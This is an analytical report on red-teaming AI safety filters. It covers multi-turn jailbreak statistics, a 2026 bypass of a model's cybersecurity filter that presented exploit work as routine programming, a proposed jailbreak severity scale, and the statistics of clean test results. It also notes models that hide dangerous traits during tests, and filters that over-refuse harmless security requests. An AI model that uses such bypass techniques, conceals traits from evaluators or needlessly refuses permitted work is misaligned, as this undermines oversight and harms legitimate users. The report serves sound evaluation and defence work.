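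Commercial or institutional pressure may affect how people interpret a result more than whether they look for it. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers had needed only simple techniques to break into American weapon systems during cybersecurity tests. CyberScoop reported that officials responsible for the weapons believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. If the same happens at AI companies, an internal red team could find as many weaknesses as an outside one and still get fewer of them fixed.

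### More people and more hours

Suppose a filter has one universal jailbreak, and any competent tester has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it in each hour of work. An internal team that spends 400 hours has an 18% chance of finding it. A crowd of outsiders that spends 4,000 hours has an 86% chance. The extra hours alone make the outsiders look far better, since every tester is assumed to be equally good.

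The amount of testing alone may explain successes like the one in the 2025 public challenge, where participants put in thousands of hours. A developer can get the same advantage by paying for more testing or running a larger bounty.

They explain the institute's results less well. Its testers needed six or seven hours of expert time on systems that large companies had presumably tested for much longer. But a New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts use custom software that sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts, and the six or seven hours may not include the time it took to write that software and learn to use it. An internal team can automate its attacks too, and doesn't have to worry about losing its account.

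### Longer conversations

Many standard safety tests send one prompt and grade one answer, but real attackers can continue after a refusal. In 2025 Cisco tested eight downloadable models with single prompts and with longer conversations, as Help Net Security's *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails* (2025) describes. On average, single-prompt attacks succeeded a little over 10% of the time, and longer conversations succeeded over 60% of the time.

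Cisco repeated the comparison in 2026 on 15 commercial models, using 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations averaging 4.8 prompts each. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives success rates for several models. The last column below, calculated from those rates, shows how often at least one of 4.8 independent attempts would succeed if each had the single-prompt success rate.

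| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Expected from repeated attempts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 16% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

For Grok and Claude, the extra attempts could explain nearly all of the increase. For GPT-5.4, they explain less than half, so the conversation itself probably helped the attacker, perhaps because the model became easier to persuade as context built up. The calculation is rough because attempts within a conversation aren't independent and the conversations varied in length.

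All three Amazon models in the study, including Nova Micro, resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts. Length alone can't explain this, because if the conversations had begun with the same attacks as the single-prompt test, more messages could only have given the attacker extra chances. The two tests must also have differed in their attacks, targets or grading, which makes Cisco's comparison a less reliable measure of the effect of length for the other models too.

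Settings also made a large difference. Turning on reasoning mode cut the attack success rate against Grok in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that the researchers found no public benchmark or developer document reporting this kind of variation. A developer could test one setting thoroughly while many of its users are in another that it hasn't tested.

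Because Cisco tested the models themselves, its rates don't show how a filtered product would perform.

Developers know that short tests miss attacks. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper on designing safety tests, which warns that single prompts and refusal rates can mislead. The company wrote that a model may handle the first message well and "respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

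Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently every time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Anthropic also wants developers to count needless refusals, since a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals but fail people in a crisis. It warns that AI graders may miss harmful information, for instance by passing an answer because it includes a warning, so developers should check the graders against human experts.

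If internal teams miss attacks because their tests are too short, developers can fix that without outsiders, and Anthropic's paper is a sign that at least one is trying. Who plays the user may still matter, because a simulated user built by the developer will try only the kinds of persuasion that its designers think of or its model generates.

### What the public doesn't see

All five explanations assume that outsiders find things insiders would miss, but they do so less often than the published record suggests. Suppose 100 jailbreaks work against a new filter. The internal team finds and fixes 90 before launch without announcing any of them, and outsiders later find five of the remaining ten. The public hears of five jailbreaks, all found by outsiders. Even if outsiders were worse at every kind of attack, everything they found in the finished product would be something the internal team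 had missed or left in place, because the weaknesses it fixed are no longer there to find.

Internal teams sometimes publish the weaknesses they find. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes how Anthropic's own tests found the model more willing to help with misuse when it operated a computer's graphical interface than when it only exchanged text. Tests of the previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results, so the weakness had lasted into a second generation before Anthropic reported it. This supports internal testing, but it also shows that a developer can overlook a whole way of using its product.

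The record of outside work is incomplete too. The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The US government never released the report on the 139 bypasses from Virginia, reportedly for political reasons. Nobody can tell from public sources whether outside testers or internal teams have more unpublished finds. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a LessWrong forum post, criticises developers for rarely explaining why their test results indicate safety. The post concerns tests of dangerous capabilities, but developers' silence about jailbreaks they have fixed leaves readers with the same difficulty.

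Independence also has practical drawbacks. The institute isn't told how leading models are trained, information that could point its testers towards likely weaknesses. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that after GAO's covert test, Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings and asked for more detail so it could reproduce them and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. By contrast, the institute's red team shares its results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. Outside testers who cooperate with the developer are less independent but probably get more weaknesses fixed.

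### Separating independence from effort

In a fair comparison of internal and outside testers, two internal teams and one outside team would separately attack the same version of a filter before the developer had fixed anything, with the same access and the same number of hours. If each team found 20 jailbreaks, and the internal teams had 12 in common while the outside team shared only three with either of them, the outsiders would clearly be searching differently. If all three lists overlapped about equally, a third internal team would have been just as useful as the outside one.

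That comparison still wouldn't show why the outsiders searched differently, because they would also differ from the internal team in background and skill. To isolate the effect of independence, the organisers could recruit 60 red-teamers from a single pool and randomly assign them to three groups of 20.

| Group | Employer | Who chooses the targets and defines success |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The developer | The developer |
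| Independent, company's targets | An outside body | The developer |
| Independent, own targets | An outside body | The testers, within the same domain |

All testers would attack the same version with the same tools, time and pay. Judges would grade the results against both definitions of harm without knowing which group each tester belonged to, and the organisers would publish the failures along with the successes. A difference between the company group and the independent group with the company's targets would come from who employs the testers. A difference between the two independent groups would come from the freedom to choose targets and define success.

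With 20 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects. If everyone eventually found a jailbreak, and the times varied about as much as waiting times for random events do, the measured ratio between two groups' average times would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, so a twofold advantage would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The organisers could also give some testers in every group three times as many hours. If the extra hours increased the number of jailbreaks found much more than changing the testers' employer did, the developer would gain more from paying for longer tests than from bringing in an independent body.

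## The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026 and the retrained filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after its own staff and several outside bodies had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon got past the cybersecurity filter within two days. The US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide, and Anthropic retrained the filter before making the model available again. People disagree about how much the bypass mattered, though nobody disputes that it worked.

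### Testing before the release

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards to vetted organisations that defend important software. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable 5, the public version, relies heavily on its filters. When the filters flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

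Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives the main test results. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside red-teaming organisations hadn't found one for long tasks either, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round. Another partner sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

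These are good results, but the testers were mostly looking for universal jailbreaks or sending requests that were plainly harmful. Neither kind of test is likely to catch a request that looks like ordinary programming but gets an answer the filter should block.

Anthropic had also tuned the filter to be cautious, though it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) reports that security researchers complained within hours. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force said that Fable 5 refused anything even loosely connected to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, thought the filter was reacting to keywords. If he was right, it could refuse many harmless requests and still miss harmful ones that avoided those keywords.

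On 10 June a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have broken through the safeguards, but this has not been confirmed. Anthropic said at the end of the month that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

### From Amazon's report to the recall

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
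| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary about the bypass |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a retrained filter |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. The government heard about it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies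 also called senior officials.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The formal order arrived shortly after 5 p.m. and barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those working at Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

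Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, stop nearly all new releases. The company had warned at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every jailbreak, but according to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no known filter can provide.

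### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Amazon's researchers had presented security work to Fable 5 as an everyday programming task. The model then identified several vulnerabilities in the code they supplied, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called this a minor jailbreak, one of three types that it separates by what the attacker obtains:

- A minor jailbreak gets content from the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous content just beyond it.
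- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of content that the filter exists to block.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Fable 5's unusually wide safety margin inconvenienced ordinary users, and it also created more bypasses to report. If a programmer asks the model to look for a common flaw in some code, a filter with a wide margin may block a request that a narrower one would allow. Anyone who then rewords the request and gets the same answer has found a jailbreak, even though the model is no more dangerous than before. The number of reported jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of how safe a product is.

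### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic mainly argued that other models could do the same. In its tests, three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work.

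Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking them away would hurt defenders.

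Most accounts of the government's reasoning come from unnamed officials. They said the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, and one told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they didn't reach the level set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's attitude, and said the recall would never have happened if the company had fixed the bypass or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

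The two sides seem to have been judging different things, since Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced with what other models could produce, while the officials worried about what it might produce, given how capable the model behind the filter was. Weaker models matched the results, which shows that Amazon's examples were easy. To find out whether the technique was harmless, a tester would have to try it on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find, and see whether the filter let those answers through. Anthropic's post doesn't report such a test. Its claim that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" would be true of Amazon's examples whatever the result of a harder test.

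The exploit also fits poorly with Anthropic's statement of 12 June, which mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic included the exploit in its account of 30 June. The policy that it published after the model's return classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, all of which the filter should block. The output was probably not dangerous, since Haiku could write it too, but "minor" understates the filter's failure, because the filter let through something that Anthropic wanted it to stop.

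The recall is poor evidence of how severe the bypass was, because the government had other disputes with Anthropic at the time and might otherwise have responded less forcefully. Herrera and Nolan describe a long fight over the Pentagon's use of Claude, and distrust over which companies had access to Mythos. They also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Fortune (2026) adds that concerns about unauthorised Chinese access reportedly played a part.

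### What the 99% figure measures

Anthropic says the retrained filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This figure measures recall on one technique, and the company did not say how many attempts it made, how much they varied or how often the old filter had blocked the same ones. A tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that a filter blocks more than 99% of them. Attempts that reuse the same few pieces of code would provide much weaker evidence.

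A per-attempt block rate also overstates the filter's protection if attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 69 attempts has about a 50% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic can suspend an account that keeps setting off the filter. Anthropic also says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

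The figure doesn't measure how well the new filter works against other techniques. Sangfor's filter improved a lot on each threat it was retrained on but very little on the next one. Anthropic may have done better, because it already had a large training set and a strong filter, but it published no results on techniques left out of the retraining.

It also gave no figure for the increase in harmless requests flagged, saying only that the new filter flags them more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained of too many refusals even before the change.

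Moussouris had predicted a side effect of this kind. She argued that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because any attempt would weaken the model for defenders, who need it to repair code, explain why the repair matters and write tests for it. If attackers' requests scored the same as ordinary debugging, a filter could block 99% of them only by blocking 99% of debugging too. The real filter must separate the two far better than that, or nobody could use Fable 5 for programming. Moussouris was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but she was right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders.

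### What the government's retest adds

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before the model returned. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

CAISI's test of the filter is useful because CAISI is outside Anthropic, and especially because its department had just restricted the model. However, the verdict comes from Anthropic's post, which doesn't give the number of hours spent, the attacks tried or the share that succeeded. The verdict covers both the old and new safeguards, but *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) applies it only to the new ones, which makes it sound like an endorsement of the fix. If CAISI thought the filter Amazon had got past was already extraordinarily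 strong, its praise doesn't show that the retraining improved anything, though it does give some support to Anthropic's view that the original bypass was minor.

A more useful result would have been how often the same new attacks succeeded against each filter when both refused ordinary coding requests at the same rate. CAISI had access to both versions, so it may have these figures. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, also tested Fable 5 later.

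### Fable 5.1 changes the rule

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and allowed even ordinary users to have it search source code for vulnerabilities. Less than three months earlier, Fable 5 had gone offline largely because Amazon had got it to do the same thing. Fable 5.1 still blocks exploit development, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to need that last capability because they often don't have the source code.

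Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, but elsewhere it describes this as 60% fewer false positives. These are different measures, because part of the drop comes from a policy change that permits vulnerability searches. For example, if 30 of every 100 interventions had been for searches that are now allowed, and the total fell to 40, then other interventions would have fallen from 70 to 40, a drop of 43%.

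The announcement compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which may mean the filter after the June retraining. If so, some of the improvement only reverses the extra false positives that the retraining had caused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives a clearer baseline, stating that the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic kept a wide margin for a model with stronger hacking skills.

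Customers had given Anthropic a commercial reason to relax the filter. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A developer loses customers if its filter blocks too much and may lose permission to sell the model if it blocks too little, and Anthropic experienced both within three months.

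Anthropic also changed how it trained the filter. It began with a set of harmful cybersecurity exchanges, rewrote them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added attacks from its automated red-teamers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, since these make large-scale abuse possible. Varied training helped Qi and colleagues' filter against unseen attacks, and Anthropic's method is closer to that than a patch for one report would be. The filter reached the maximum score on Anthropic's test of harmful requests, so that test can no longer measure improvement in later versions.

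The system card goes too far in concluding that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. It bases this on the filter consistently handing cybersecurity tests to Opus 4.8. The conclusion is true for someone who asks openly, but a person with a working jailbreak would reach the model behind the filter. In Anthropic's tests with safeguards off, that model wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on part of an outdated Firefox browser with some defences removed. In June, the government was concerned about this kind of gap between the filtered product and the model underneath.

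### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the June dispute on the lack of an agreed way to rate a jailbreak. It is drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes.

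| Axis | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do as much | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

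The sum of the four scores sets a provisional level, which a reviewer can raise but not lower. A reviewer might raise it because a single output is very dangerous, the developer can't fix the flaw soon, or the jailbreak and other known ones make each other worse when combined. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is.

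Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today scores zero, because every scanner already detects it and the attacker gains nothing.

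If Anthropic's account of the weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would also score zero, and the jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market would rank as informational. A government scorer could argue that Amazon's examples understate what the technique can do and give it a higher capability gain from the start. Moussouris's view that nobody could properly fix the flaw would also be a reason to raise the level, if the draft lets reviewers raise a finding whose scoring stopped at zero. The parties could have stated their disagreement more easily using the scale, but they would still have had to settle it.

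Measuring against existing tools also has a weakness that grows over time. Suppose five companies sell models that can find a certain kind of dangerous flaw, and people can bypass the filters on all five. Each company can correctly say that a jailbreak of its model adds little, because attackers could use one of the other four. All five jailbreaks score zero, although fixing all of them would make attackers' work much harder. Scorers could avoid this by comparing a jailbreak only with what people can get from other models without bypassing their safeguards.

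The new scale has already affected how Anthropic reports its tests. In June it said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, while for Fable 5.1 it says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity one. The later claim may be weaker, because a universal jailbreak could score below critical if it is hard to use and its finder keeps it secret. Readers would need the scores of the jailbreaks testers found to know how much weaker.

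### Who should do the scoring

Anthropic has the best information for scoring a jailbreak of its own model, because it can see the logs and can run the model without safeguards to measure what an attacker would gain. It also has the most to lose from a high score. In June it had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. The rule against lowering scores gives some protection against pressure to play down a finding, but it applies only after somebody has set the first score, so the pressure moves to the first score.

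The other candidates for scoring jailbreaks have interests too. A researcher hoping for a reward would want a high score. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells its own models and is helping to write the scale. Government testers may know more about real attackers, but after the events of June, it is hard to believe that a federal agency would ignore the administration's feelings about a company when scoring a jailbreak of that company's model.

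A small outside panel would probably be the best choice, provided it could test the technique on the unguarded model. The panel and the developer could score the four axes independently, then publish both sets of scores but not the technique. If they disagree, the higher score should stand until someone has tested the disputed point. The panel would need to produce a first score within about a day, because the worldwide suspension after the June bypass came little more than a day after Jassy's call.

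Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. For the most severe jailbreaks, it says it will start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. These steps should shorten the time between a report and a repair, but a lack of reporting channels didn't cause the June crisis. Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass before Jassy mentioned it to the White House, but there was no judgement of its severity that both Anthropic and the government would accept.

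## What a red-team result proves and how to design a stronger test

The argument over Fable 5 was about what a successful attack meant, but a failed attack is harder to interpret. If a red team spends a month on a filter and gets nothing past it, the filter may be strong, or the testers may have lacked the time or ideas to beat it. Their report would look much the same either way.

Some researchers therefore hold a third position, between the developers and the critics of tuning. They agree that red-teaming finds real faults but deny that it can certify a system as safe. To certify it, testers would have to show, to a stated standard, that dangerous failures are absent or rarer than some limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a modest version of this point. It describes red-teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities but notes that red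 teams sometimes miss them. Few would dispute that, but people disagree about how much a clean result is worth, and much of the answer is arithmetic.

### Vague exercises and unprovable claims

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six early exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2 and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. The organisers had no shared definition of red-teaming. Some tested once and others in rounds. Some used experts as attackers, some used crowdworkers, and some used language models. Testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers came easily, so harder subjects may have gone untested. Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises.

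Feffer and colleagues concluded that using red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They listed questions for organisers to answer, including which version they are testing, whether the testers have a real attacker's resources, and who must fix what they find. Anthropic answered many of these questions for its later bounties by publishing hours, numbers of target questions and grading rules, so organisers can be specific if they want to.

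*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments, four of them only for comparison. Many call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or that its capacity for catastrophic harm stays within bounds. But a model that conceals a dangerous trait during tests gives the same answers as a model without the trait, so no number of answers can tell the two apart, however well the tests are organised. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want evidence from inside the model as well. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but outside verifiers rarely get the access such probes require.

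They limit the argument to claims that some high-consequence property is absent. They consider behavioural tests often good enough for narrower properties, such as robustness to a specified set of attacks. A test can therefore support the claim that a safety filter blocks 95% of the specified attacks, but "no universal jailbreak exists" is a claim of absence.

The main difficulty in testing filters is that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible attacks, so they can't establish that no universal jailbreak exists. Concealment is less of a problem, because a classifier gives the same text the same score whether or not anybody is testing it.

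### Kaur's argument, step by step

How much can a limited number of attacks establish? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that testers can calculate this before they start. The argument runs as follows:

1. State two possibilities. Either the system gives harmful answers at a worrying rate *p*, or it does so at a lower, acceptable rate *r* × *p*. Kaur usually sets *r* to one half.
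2. Work out how likely a clean result is in each case. With *n* independent test prompts, the chance of seeing no harmful answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ at the worrying rate and (1 − *rp*)ⁿ at the acceptable one.
3. Divide the first chance by the second. This gives the factor by which a clean result should change the odds that the rate is the worrying one.
4. Decide how small that factor, τ, has to be. If releasing an unsafe system would cost *L* times as much as a needless delay, and the odds before the test are *O*, then τ = 1 ÷ (*L* × *O*).
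5. Solve for the number of prompts: *n* ≈ ln(1/τ) ÷ (*p* × (1 − *r*)).
6. Compare that number with the largest test anyone could afford, which Kaur takes to be 100,000 independent prompts.

AdvBench is a widely used public set of 520 harmful prompts. If the worrying rate is one harmful answer in 1,000, the factor is 0.77. Someone who gave the worrying rate a 50% probability before the test would still give it about 44% after a perfect result.

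The table gives the number of prompts that a clean result needs, with the acceptable rate at half the worrying one.

| Worrying rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Sets of this size can support strong claims about common harms but almost none about rare ones. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds once the worrying rate falls below about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate for any type of weapon is that low, because nobody has measured these rates well.

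Calling half the worrying rate "acceptable" is lenient. In the top row it means one harmful answer in 200, which nobody would accept for help with a pathogen. Comparing the worrying rate with a rate near zero would roughly halve every number in the table, but the numbers in the bottom rows would still be too large to be practical.

Kaur also defends benchmarks against their harsher critics by pointing out that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But even a single failure in that test favours the acceptable rate, because a system at the worrying rate would produce about five harmful answers and one at the acceptable rate between two and three. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the system only when the worrying rate is between about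 0.13% and 0.27%.

All of this concerns how often harm occurs. Whether a system can produce a given harmful output at all is a separate question. Kaur agrees that one reproduced failure is strong evidence that it can, and that a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't. Universal jailbreaks mostly raise this second question, since an attacker needs only one.

### How many trials is an expert worth?

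An expert adjusts each prompt after seeing the last reply, so the prompts aren't independent. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial requires a different person to start again without shared notes. By this rule, the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system in the 2026 bounty count as fewer trials, closer to the number of people who worked separately.

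A single campaign can still provide strong evidence. If a campaign would break a weak filter 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, its failure cuts the odds that the filter is weak ninefold. That is about the same reduction as 4,400 clean prompts would give when the worrying rate is one in 1,000. But if the campaign would break the acceptable filter 85% of the time, five failures in a row are weaker evidence than that one failure. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real red team.

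Testers could measure the first rate by running the same attacks on a positive control, a system they know to be vulnerable. Kaur says developers routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their testers break them.

Developers often don't report simpler counts either. For Claude 2, Anthropic tested 328 held-out prompts and found a harmful response to four, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. It sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would care about that missing figure because they receive individual responses. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials.

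### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison that includes hundreds of failures as well as clean results. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from papers, code and online forums. These blocks have more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

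Each attack then went through three stages, separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats:

- It had to work on at least four of eight harmful requests in a subject.
- If it did, it faced 24 new requests and had to work on half of them.
- The survivors faced all 72 requests for the subject, and counted as universal if they worked on at least 75%.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
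|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one subject, compared with 6% of the random ones. Both kinds of attack did best in nearly the same subjects, so the expert hadn't found a different kind of weakness. Low-effort random search is therefore a good way to learn which systems are weak, but it badly understates how exposed they are to an experienced attacker.

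The dollar figures in the table's last row mix two measures. The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 comes from a model of an attacker who screens attacks cheaply, confirms the promising ones and stops at the first success. By the second measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the subject. In every subject except biology, the strong models' minimum cost is still at least about 70 times Grok's.

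In biology, the estimated cost exceeds $14,200 for all four models, and no attack was universal on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result by saying $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every subject tested. The technical report supports that price only for an attack that is universal in at least one subject.

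FAR.AI published the results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which asks developers to block readily available jailbreaks using defences that other companies already use. Timm and colleagues treat failure as proof that a developer lags behind current best practice, but they don't treat a pass as proof of security. This approach is right because it is much easier to prove that a system has a fault than to prove that it has none.

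### What a thousand failed attacks rule out

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,000 random attacks from FAR.AI's generator. If a share *q* of the attacks the generator can produce are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 independent draws contain none is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is 0.3%. So, with 95% confidence, the true share is below about 0.3%.

Many attacks could still work. If 0.3% of them did, someone who drew another 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked, and 300,000 of the 100 million combinations would be universal jailbreaks.

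| Attacks without a success | Upper limit on the share that work | Working attacks that could remain among 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |

The last column is approximate for FAR.AI's test, which drew evenly from 23 core strategies and not from every combination alike.

The same limit applies to the $14,200, which is a minimum for the average cost. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker needs about 330 tries on average, but one attacker in ten succeeds within about 35, so a lucky attacker could pay about a tenth of that amount. The figure also assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

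The clean results are more impressive than the bound alone suggests, because Grok and Gemini served as positive controls. Ineffective attacks can't explain the zeros, since 77% of the expert's set worked on another company's flagship model.

But the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be especially effective against the strongest systems. Even for fixed attacks, anyone generalising beyond the 23 core strategies has far fewer than 1,000 independent trials. If attacks built on the same strategy had a correlation of just 0.1, Kaur's correction for related prompts would reduce the 1,000 to roughly 190 independent trials, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to about 1.6%.

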